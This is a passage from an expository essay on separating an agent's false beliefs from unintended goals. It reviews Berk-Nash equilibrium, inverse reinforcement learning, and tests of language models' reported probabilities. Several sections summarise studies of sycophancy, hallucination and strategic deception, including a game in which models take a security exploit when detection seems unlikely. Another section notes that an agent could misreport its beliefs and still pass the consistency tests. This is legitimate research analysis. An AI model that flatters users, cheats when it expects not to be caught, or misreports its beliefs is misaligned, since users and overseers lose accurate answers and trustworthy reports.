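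1. Fit the model to the data that the policy generates, by finding the values of θ that minimize K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · E[ ln( Q(y | x) / Qθ(y | x) ) ]. The sum runs over actions and the expectation uses the true probabilities.
2. Check that every action the policy takes has the highest expected payoff under some single belief over those best-fitting values.

K is a weighted Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data. Actions the agent never takes have zero weight, so the data don't restrict beliefs about them. If the true distribution is among the agent's hypotheses, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming.

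In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. On average the seller sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. Sales at these prices fit the line 42 − 4 × price, but the seller only considers lines with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. If the seller always charges 2, the line 40 − 3 × price fits the data perfectly. That line predicts a revenue of 100 at the high price, so the seller switches to 10. Sales then fall to 2 units, and every line the seller considers that fits this result predicts more revenue at 2.

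Neither price is stable on its own. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, believing that both bring in about 66.7. Charging 10 instead of 2 actually lowers expected revenue by 48, but the seller never learns the true line from this evidence because the seller has ruled it out.

In another example, an instructor praises or criticizes a student after each performance. The feedback has no effect, and performances vary at random. Because of regression to the mean, the student usually does better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. The instructor's model leaves this out, so criticism seems to help and praise seems to harm. If insincere feedback lowers the instructor's payoff by 1.81 times the performance's distance from the average, then in equilibrium the instructor criticizes about 84 percent of performances, although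 only half are below average.

A misspecified model can also lead to the right action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a taxpayer who assumes their marginal tax rate is constant when it actually rises with income. If income shocks are normally distributed, the taxpayer learns the correct expected marginal rate at their chosen level of effort, and so works the optimal amount. A taxpayer who confuses the marginal rate with the lower average rate works too much. A false belief therefore explains a bad action only if it affects how the agent compares the available options.

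Esponda and Pouzo prove that if Bayesian learners who maximize their current payoff settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their proof adds small random variations to the payoffs. The result doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle.

### Sycophancy and deception as best responses

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models and argue that sycophancy, hallucination and strategic deception can be best responses to a misspecified model of the environment. They use Berk-Nash rationalizability, a broader concept than equilibrium that also covers behaviour that cycles forever.

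Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In Xu and colleagues' model, the agent seeks approval and can either agree with a user's false claim or correct it. Let p be the true probability of approval for agreeing and q the probability for correcting. The agent's model has only one parameter, θ. It assumes that if agreeing earns approval with probability θ, correcting earns it with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both. If a share m of the agent's answers agree with the user, the best-fitting value is

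θ⋆ = m · p + (1 − m) · (1 − q).

The agent prefers to agree if θ⋆ is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of 60 percent of agreements and 90 percent of corrections. An agent that always agrees comes to believe that θ is 0.6, infers that corrections would earn approval only 40 percent of the time, and continues to agree. If corrections make up a tenth of its answers, θ⋆ is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and it still prefers to agree. It keeps this preference as long as more than 80 percent of its answers are agreements. An agent that starts by always correcting users continues to correct them.

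| Which answers earn approval more than half the time? | Agent with the one-parameter model | Agent that knows p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Only agreements | Agrees | Agrees |
| Only corrections | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both | Can settle on either | Chooses whichever earns more approval |
| Neither | Alternates | Chooses whichever earns more approval |

Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a truthful answer.

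Their model of deception concerns risk. In the version they tested, an honest report earns 10 points, while a security exploit earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the system detects it. The exploit has the higher expected value if the probability of detection is below (100 − 10) / 200 = 0.45. The agent can only consider detection probabilities within an interval. If the whole interval is below 0.45, the agent keeps cheating however often it is caught, and if the whole interval is above 0.45, it stays honest.

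If the interval includes values on both sides of 0.45 and the true risk is higher than 0.45, honesty is a fragile equilibrium. An honest agent gathers no evidence about detection, so it can't rule out the optimistic beliefs that would lead it to cheat. The lift example has the same problem, but here the agent does better by not experimenting.

The experiments covered six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. All are now well behind the best available models. Xu and colleagues ran more than 30,000 trials with over 1.5 million interactions. They put the ten most recent choices and results in each prompt and treated this as a form of belief updating, without retraining the models.

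In the sycophancy experiment, Xu and colleagues prompted models to maximize a user satisfaction score by agreeing with or correcting a user who made false claims, such as that the earth is flat. They tested a 10 × 10 grid of approval probabilities, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point, and measured behaviour in the last fifth of each run. The median rate of agreement was near zero for all six models when only corrections usually earned approval, and the models agreed almost all the time when only agreement did. Results varied much more from run to run when both choices or neither usually earned approval. The models switched answers most often when neither did, as the theory predicted.

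In the deception experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the true probability of detection from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 points and gave the models one of three system prompts. Models told that the risk of detection was below 10 percent almost always chose the exploit, even when detection was almost certain, while models told that it was above 90 percent almost never did, even when detection was impossible. The third prompt told models to use the observed frequency of detection but keep their estimate between 10 and 60 percent. These models chose the exploit less as the risk rose, but still chose it often at risks above 45 percent.

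### Whether the models hold these beliefs

Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's prior beliefs, rather than the facts, determine whether it behaves safely. The deception experiment is weak evidence for this. The optimistic prompt told models to rarely update their estimate, "even after failures", so their persistence may only show that they followed instructions. The pessimistic prompt also told models that safety was their highest priority. This changed their goal as well as their belief, and a model with that priority could refuse a risk-free exploit without misjudging the risk.

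The sycophancy experiment is a better test, because the prompt did not dictate a belief and the theory made a specific prediction about when models would alternate. But Xu and colleagues measured only how often the models agreed and how often they switched, and a much simpler rule that needs no model of the user would produce a similar pattern. Under this rule, a model repeats its last answer if it earned approval and switches if it didn't. It would switch on 80 percent of steps when both answers earn approval 20 percent of the time, and on 10 percent of steps when both earn it 90 percent of the time. When agreeing earns approval 90 percent of the time and correcting earns it 10 percent of the time, the model would agree 90 percent of the time.

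The comparison with a perfectly informed agent is also too limited, because a learner with a correct model but little evidence could get stuck on agreeing, just as the courier gets stuck on the stairs. For example, with only ten past answers in its prompt, the learner might have no record of a correction.

A more discriminating test would give models a history in which 27 of 45 agreements and all 5 corrections had earned approval. A learner that estimated the two rates separately would probably start correcting users, while the one-parameter model would estimate θ at 27/50 = 0.54 and keep agreeing.

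Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show why a test of this kind is necessary. If a suitable prior can make almost any computable policy optimal, finding a belief that would justify an agent's behaviour is poor evidence that the agent holds that belief. Even more explanations are possible if the agent's goal can vary too.

Even if the models did hold a false belief, the real problem could still be their goals. If users approve of agreement 90 percent of the time and of correction 60 percent of the time, agreeing is objectively optimal for an agent that wants approval. For a developer who wants accurate answers, this is a goal failure, and teaching the agent more about its users would not fix it. Similarly, in the deception game, a perfectly informed agent with the stated payoffs cheats whenever the risk of detection is below 0.45.

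Xu and colleagues propose "Subjective Model Engineering", which would make agents unable to form beliefs optimistic enough to justify unsafe actions. When the real risk of detection is low, this method would keep the agent honest by giving it a false belief about that risk. If the agent learned the truth, its goal would still favour cheating.

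## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from beliefs

An agent acts on its beliefs and its goal together, so a false belief and an unintended goal can produce the same behaviour. Watching the agent for longer doesn't always help. To tell the two apart, an observer has to assume something about the belief or the goal, or change one of them.

### Three couriers that always agree

Let p be the probability that the courier gives to the addressee being in the west. Let u(west) and u(east) be the worth to the courier of a correct delivery at each door, with a wrong delivery worth 0. The courier goes west whenever

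p · u(west) > (1 − p) · u(east).

The original courier had p = 0.8 and valued both deliveries equally. A second courier might think the two doors equally likely but value a western delivery four times as much. A third might correctly think the addressee is probably in the east, but value a western delivery 16 times as much.

| Probability on "west" | Worth of a delivery, west / east | Expected value, west / east | Value of reading the board first |
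|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 / 10 | 8 / 2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 16 / 4 | 8 / 2 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 40 / 2.5 | 8 / 2 | 9 |

If the intended goal values both deliveries equally, the first courier's wrong turn is a belief failure and the third's is a goal failure. Yet all three couriers always choose alike, because they agree on the value of every option, including the detour to the notice board. They also respond alike to new evidence. If the notice points east, and such notices are right four times in five, all three become indifferent between the doors. Probability and worth affect the choice only through their product, which is the same in every row.

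A side bet can separate a courier's beliefs from its goals only if the courier values a point equally wherever the addressee is. In that case, a ticket that pays 10 points if the addressee is in the west should be worth 8 points to the first courier, 5 to the second and 2 to the third.

### Prizes whose worth depends on the state

Decision theorists call this difficulty state-dependent utility. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 20 percent chance of drought, and that extra money would be worth four times as much in a drought as in a normal year. The farmer would be just willing to accept an even-money bet on drought, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. An observer who assumed that money is always worth the same would conclude that the farmer thought the chance of drought was 50 percent.

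Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is the best-known derivation of beliefs from choices. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms, the person chooses as though maximizing expected utility with a single probability distribution. One axiom requires the person to rank prizes in the same order in every state. Another requires the person to prefer betting on the same event whatever the size of the prize.

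Savage's representation gives a prize the same utility in every state, but even these axioms do not establish that it has the same utility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined this gap in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), and Edi Karni has made the same criticism. If we multiply each state's probability by its own positive weight, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and divide the utilities in each state by that state's weight, every preference stays the same but the beliefs change. The probability distribution is unique only if the observer assumes that utility does not vary with the state.

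### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring goals from actions, starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even when the agent is perfectly rational and the environment is known. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere fits anything the agent does, because it makes every policy optimal.

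The basic method also assumes that the agent acts optimally in the real environment. Someone who applied it to the first courier would infer that the courier wants to go west. Researchers could allow for mistakes, but they would then have to infer how the agent makes them as well as what it wants.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's goals and its beliefs. They describe an agent as a planner combined with a reward function. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's biases, false beliefs and limits on reasoning. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward.

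A courier that always goes west could therefore have any of these descriptions:

- It ignores its reward function and goes west regardless.
- It gets a reward for going west and maximizes reward.
- It gets a penalty for going west and minimizes reward.

More observation would not show which reward function is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Whatever policy a helper adopts, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with the observed behaviour.

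When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A few more instructions turn that policy into one of the degenerate pairs above, so those pairs are within a small constant of the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize instead of maximize also takes only a few instructions, so choosing the simplest pair can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

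These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this by pointing out that a reasonable description must specify the strength of every human bias, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want or how they tend to reason.

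A natural assumption is that the agent maximizes expected utility under some belief. This rules out the courier that minimizes its reward, but all three couriers in the table remain possible.

### How far behaviour limits predictions

Behaviour is more informative if the observer knows the agent's goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much behaviour then reveals about the agent's choices in a new environment. The paper assumes that the agent maximizes a known utility between 0 and 1 and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning the causal mechanisms behind those predictions.

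In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Of every five patients, two have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of them, and treatment 0 works for only one. The AI's developers consider using it for patients who take a second drug, which holds everyone at that blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three patients would respond to either treatment at that pressure. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would work for all three and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse. The difference it expects between treatment 1's success rate and treatment 0's could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

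More generally, let z be the value at which the new environment fixes some variable, and let Y be the agent's utility. If the observer has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out a decision d⋆ exactly when some other decision d satisfies

E[Y | z, d] · P(z | d) > E[Y | z, d⋆] · P(z | d⋆) + 1 − P(z | d⋆).

The left side is the value of d if it fails in every case the data don't cover. The right side is the value of d⋆ if it succeeds in every such case. For the medical AI, the left side is 0.4 for treatment 1 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0, so the AI might still choose treatment 0. If four in five patients had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the left side would be 0.8 and the right side 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

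Weaker assumptions give wider bounds. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI pursues a proxy that registers success at least 90 percent of the time when the intended measure does, the limit is −0.64. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, the limit is −1, and the observer can learn nothing about the AI's preference from past behaviour. The same is true if the AI learns that the environment has changed but not how.

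Diagnosing the AI's failure matters most in this situation. Suppose the AI chooses treatment 0 for the new patients and they do badly. Its flawless record with the original patients is compatible with either a false belief about the second drug's effects or a proxy goal that had never led to a bad choice before.

### Changing what the agent knows

An experimenter can learn more by intervening. Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children understand that people act on what they believe. In a typical version, a character puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and someone else moves the toy to a box. A child who understands the character's mistake predicts that the character will look in the basket. The story changes what the character knows without changing the character's desire for the toy.

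The same manipulation can help diagnose the courier. If the experimenter shows it that the addressee is in the east, a courier with a false belief should turn east, while one looking for the charger should still go west. But the third courier in the table also turns east once it is certain of the addressee's location, even though it values western deliveries too highly. A change of direction therefore shows that the agent cares where the addressee is, but does not prove that a false belief caused the original mistake.

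To tell the three couriers apart, the experimenter needs to replace their beliefs with a known probability. Suppose the addressee chooses a room each morning by tossing a fair coin, and the couriers know it. The values of going west and east become 5 and 5 for the first courier, 8 and 2 for the second, and 20 and 1.25 for the third. The experimenter can then increase the worth of an eastern delivery until each courier switches to going east. The first switches after any increase, the second when the worth has more than quadrupled, and the third when it has grown more than 16-fold.

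This method works only if the agent believes the new information and the information doesn't change its goal. The second condition is easy to break with language models because a prompt can act as both information and instruction, as Xu and colleagues' pessimistic prompt did. An agent that ignores the new information could also have a decision failure rather than an unintended goal.

Without an intervention, an observer has to assume either the goal or the belief to infer the other. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can interpret people's actions, uses questions about people searching containers for objects. The questions either give the person's goal and ask about their belief, or give the belief and ask about the goal. For example, a person might pass a cupboard and never come back to it. If they are looking for a particular object, they probably don't think it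 is inside. If they know what is inside, they are probably looking for something else.

### Varying the environment

Amin and Singh assume that the agent knows its environment, and they use changes in that environment to discover its goal. They first set aside differences that never affect behaviour, such as whether rewards are in dollars or cents. Some ambiguity remains because behaviour in a single environment may fit several goals. A mouse that always runs to one corner of a maze might want only the food there, or it might also like a second spot along its route. Moving the walls so that the second spot is off the route can force the mouse to choose between going straight to the food and making a detour.

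If the experimenter can design any environment, a short procedure finds the whole reward function. The experimenter first uses the agent's pairwise choices to identify the best and worst states. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. If it is indifferent at α = 0.9, the state's reward is a tenth of the way from the worst to the best. Because the experimenter can test every state at once and halve the range of α each time, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

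Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. An algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error in estimating any square's reward averaged 0.27 points over 20 simulations, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 no matter how the researchers tuned the method.

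These results depend on the simulated agent planning perfectly in the true maze. A mouse that wrongly thought a passage was blocked would take a longer route, and the algorithm would incorrectly attribute the detour to a preference. The gamble has the same weakness, because the agent must know α.

Experimenters can also vary the goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for extracting that model from the agent's policy. The model becomes more accurate as the goals involve more steps, but for one-step goals the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The proof relies on the agent being competent, so it is better suited to showing what a successful agent must know than to finding the false belief behind a failure.

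### Inferring false beliefs from known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, look for false beliefs directly. They observe people doing tasks with known rewards and search for the rules of the environment under which those people's actions would have been nearly optimal. Their model allows for some noise by making better actions more probable but not certain.

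Watching someone do one task is not enough to identify their beliefs. If they are trying to reach a target, the belief that every button leads straight to it would explain any sequence of buttons they press. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and assume that the person has the same beliefs in all of them. It is much harder to invent, after the fact, a false belief that explains the person's attempts to reach nine different targets.

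The researchers tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, and each player made five attempts per place. The researchers compared these attempts with 100 random settings of the game's physics. The players' actions made more sense in a slower game with weaker forces than in the one they were playing.

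The researchers then used the slower physics to help the players. For each button press, a program worked out where the spacecraft would have gone in the slower game and chose the real thruster action that came closest to taking it there. Each player made 45 attempts with this help and 45 without. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

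This is good evidence that the inferred physics was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed in it. The help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 percent, which would also benefit players who understood the game perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the true rules but plan with simpler ones because the true rules require too much calculation. Such players would need a slower game or more practice, and correcting their beliefs would not help.

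Much of the accuracy also came from knowing the rewards in some tasks. In a simulated grid world, where the researchers knew the right answer, a method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Bayesian theory of mind, an approach that Chris Baker and colleagues developed to model how people interpret one another, nevertheless tries to infer both. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a version of the calculation, which in outline is

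P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal, beliefs) · P(actions | goal, beliefs).

The last term is based on the assumption that the agent acts more or less rationally on its goal and beliefs. The term before it is the observer's prior, or how plausible each combination seemed before the agent acted. The paper's own model is simplified so that the agent knows its environment perfectly, and the observer has to infer only the goal and the true state.

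The last term is the same for all three couriers, so an observer who starts out 90 percent sure that a courier values both doors equally will still be 90 percent sure after watching it go west. The observer may well be right, since most couriers probably have no favourite door, but that confidence comes from the prior, not the behaviour.

Inverse rational control, a related method from neuroscience, also fits an internal model and a reward function together. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) uses it, assuming that an agent maximizes its own reward according to its own understanding of the task. The researchers then look for the inferred beliefs in the agent's neural activity, which provides evidence beyond behaviour. The method is intended for animals, but this demonstration used an artificial neural network. According to Xaq Pitkow, the study's corresponding author, the researchers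 trained the network on a foraging task and found the neural properties that implemented the inferred thoughts.

*Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* reports that mice rely on an expectation they form from their own previous actions, and that activity throughout the brain, from sensory to motor regions, carries information about it. This expectation predicts their choices especially well when there is no visible stimulus.

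Even if researchers found an inferred belief in neural activity, they still couldn't tell which courier was the right one. The three couriers' odds on "west" are 4, 1 and 1/4. New evidence multiplies all three by the same factor, so the differences between their log odds stay the same. A regression that recovered one courier's log odds from neural activity could therefore recover another's with only a change of intercept. Researchers need a measure of belief that doesn't come from the agent's choices, such as the agent's report or a probe trained on facts about the environment.

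### Goals, capabilities and competing descriptions

Agents also fail because a task is too hard for them. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect limited capabilities instead of a missing goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring capabilities first. They define goal-directedness as

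(actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the agent's capabilities − random score).

A model that does as well as its capabilities allow scores 1, even if it performs badly, and one that acts at random scores 0.

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked a model to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using measurements with random errors of about 10 percent. They separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then used its errors on that smaller task to simulate which blocks it would have chosen if it had measured as carefully while building the tower.

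None of the eight models tested was fully goal-directed on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight date from early 2025 or before and are now obsolete. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its capabilities allowed.

The score shows that a model could have done better, but not why it didn't. The model might wrongly think that one measurement is enough, or it might have learned in training to keep its answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such background goals could conflict with precise measurement. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. This makes a false belief about the measurements less likely in that case,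 but doesn't rule out a preference for finishing quickly or a decision failure.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They give the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other way of seeking it. They accept that taking capabilities into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help here. But adding a second mouse creates another problem. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it could be trying to mislead its rival, or it could have a poor sense of smell.

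Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent may not help either, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tried to predict each network's task from its weights. The predictions were no better than chance. This is limited evidence about agents, since sorting data points is a very simple kind of goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that their choice of predictor may have contributed to the failure.

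Their most general objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. An agent can also pursue cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. They accept that such measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

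To diagnose a failure, an observer often needs only to distinguish the intended goal from particular rivals. Moving the charger can show whether the courier is heading for it or for the addressee. The courier might want the charger's warmth rather than its electricity, but its wrong turn is a goal failure either way. The difference matters when someone tries to correct the fault, because a courier that wants warmth may look for a radiator once the charger is gone.

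## Testing the beliefs an agent reports

The easiest way to find out what a language model believes is to ask it. If the courier reports a probability of 0.8 for "west", researchers have an estimate of its belief that doesn't come from its choice of door. But the report may have nothing to do with how the model acts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests of whether a reported probability could be the belief behind a model's choices. Neither test requires researchers to know the model's goal.

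Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It might be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it might be trying not to bother the patient. A developer who could trust the agent's reported confidence could tell which problem to fix.

### Asking in a separate conversation

Asking people about their beliefs can change the choices that researchers want to study. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), an economics paper, mentions an experiment in which paying people for accurate reports gave them a reason to behave differently. The experimenters tried to limit the problem by keeping those incentives weak.

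Researchers can ask a language model for a belief and a decision in separate conversations. Yamin and colleagues describe a patient and ask for the probability of a disease, then give the same description in a new conversation and ask for a diagnosis. The model can't see its earlier answer, so it can't adjust the diagnosis to match.

### Agents that are roughly rational

Any test of a belief needs some assumption about how beliefs lead to actions. Yamin and colleagues assume a perturbed utility maximizer, an agent that favours actions with higher expected value but doesn't always take the best one. It gives each action a a probability λ(a), and chooses these probabilities to maximize

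Σ λ(a) · [ Σ b(θ) · u(a, θ) ] − C(λ).

Here θ is the true state, such as whether the patient is ill, b is the agent's belief, and u is the value of an action in a state. The square brackets contain the action's expected value. C is a strictly convex function that penalizes some mixtures of actions more than others. One choice of C gives an agent that takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Another gives an agent that gives up some value to stay close to a default policy, as many language models do because of their training. An agent of this kind can have an occasional decision failure and still pass both tests.

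The value u can depend on the action and the true state, but not on the evidence x, such as the patient's record. Without this restriction, a researcher could assign a value of 1 to the action the agent took for each record and 0 to every other action. Every agent would then count as rational, even one with no beliefs about the disease.

### Knowing more than it says

The first test checks whether the report is sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information about the truth that the agent used in its choice. If so, once researchers know the reported probability p, the action a should give no further information about the patient's illness θ, which means that a and θ are independent given p.

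The invented agent below fails this test. It diagnosed 200 patients and reported a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7 for each.

| Reported probability | Diagnosis | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Disease | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 0.3 | No disease | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |
| 0.7 | Disease | 80 | 62 | 77.5% |
| 0.7 | No disease | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients at 0.3 were ill and 70 of the 100 at 0.7. Yet among the patients at 0.3, those the agent diagnosed with the disease were far more likely to have it than the others. The agent must have used information that its report left out. To measure the gap, researchers can predict illness from the report alone and then from both the report and the diagnosis. Adding the diagnosis reduces the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.1875, about 11 percent.

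An agent can also fail the test without intending to mislead. Suppose it believes the probability of disease is 0.45 for half its patients and 0.55 for the other half, is right on average in both groups, and rounds every report to 0.5. If it diagnoses disease only when its belief is above 0.5, its diagnoses will distinguish the two groups even though its reports do not. Random variation in the reports has the same effect.

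The restriction on u can also make a preference look like knowledge. Suppose an agent reports a 0.3 probability of illness for equal numbers of old and young patients, when the true rates are 50 percent for the old and 10 percent for the young. It diagnoses only the old patients, because it thinks a missed diagnosis is worse for them. Its diagnoses then predict illness better than its reports do, so it fails the test, even though it reported its false belief honestly and chose whom to diagnose based on its values.

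### Choices that move with the report

The second test checks whether the agent's choices change in a sensible direction as the reported probability rises. For each action, let d(a) = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0) be how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. If q(a | p) is the share of cases with report p in which the agent takes action a, then

Σ q(a | p) · d(a)

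should never fall as p rises.

Suppose the agent can diagnose disease, diagnose no disease, or defer. When it reports a low probability of disease, it defers in 20 percent of cases and diagnoses no disease in the other 80 percent. When it reports a middle probability, it defers in 60 percent, diagnoses disease in 20 percent and diagnoses no disease in 20 percent. When it reports a high probability, it defers in 20 percent and diagnoses disease in 80 percent. The agent still passes the test, even though deferring becomes more common and then less common as the reported probability rises. If d is 0 for "no disease", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "disease", the sum of d weighted by these frequencies rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9.

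Yamin and colleagues don't know the real values of d, so they search for the ones that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. In this example, that smallest rise is 0.4. If it were negative, no values of d could make the choices consistent with the reports.

### What a pass leaves open

An agent that reports random numbers and chooses random actions, without looking at the patient, passes the first test. Its action carries no information about the illness, so it can't add any to the report. Yamin and colleagues use this example to show why sufficiency isn't enough on its own.

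Yamin and colleagues prove that, if C need only be convex rather than strictly convex, a model passes both tests exactly when it behaves like some roughly rational agent that really holds the reported belief. Passing doesn't show that the model itself holds the belief. They point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

With only two possible states, the tests also can't detect a consistent distortion of the reported probabilities. A model that always reported half its real probability would get the same results as one that reported the real probability, because halving every report keeps the cases in the same order and loses no information. Similarly, each of the three couriers that always agree could report another's belief and pass.

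Passing also does not show that the agent's goal is right. An agent that deliberately diagnosed ill patients as healthy could pass both tests, because its choices would fit a goal that rewards misdiagnosis.

### The size of the gap in medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks. Two used real records, one of structural heart disease and the other of diabetes or prediabetes. The other two used probability models of fever and crying in children that an expert in paediatric medicine built. For each task, they sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times, using GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Stronger models have since replaced all these models.

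All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency. The table gives the size of the failures, averaged over the four tasks, and how much the reports varied.

| Model | Cut in prediction error from adding the action (95% interval) | Spread of reports when the question is repeated | Difference in reports when the prompt mentions scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
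| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The gap was largest for heart disease, at 16.3 percent, and smallest for fever, at 2.1 percent. For diabetes, Llama's diagnoses improved the prediction by about 30 percent, while the other models' diagnoses improved it by less than 1 percent. Llama's reports also changed most when Yamin and colleagues told it they would score its estimates by squared error.

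On the second test, choices clearly moved with the reports in nine of the 16 combinations. Another six were consistent with choices never moving the wrong way, and only Llama on fever clearly failed.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' reports are imperfect but informative. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, because reports for a single patient typically varied by about 0.1. Recalibrating the reports didn't remove the gap, but recalibration can't restore details lost to rounding or random variation.

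### One belief behind many answers

A follow-up by Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allows for noise by treating a belief as a hidden number that every answer reflects imperfectly. They put 16 questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. For each decision they assumed that

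log odds of choosing "yes" = α + β · (log odds of z),

where z is the hidden belief, β is positive, and each question has its own α and β.

For the most capable models, this single number predicted answers that Smolin and Wilder had held back. It ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, and adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. In the best models, the answer to one direct request for a probability had over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' reports predicted their decisions much less well.

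Smolin and Wilder also repeated the sufficiency test using the inferred belief in place of a single report. The violations averaged less than 5 percent in relative terms for highly capable models. This version is easier to pass because they inferred the belief partly from the decisions.

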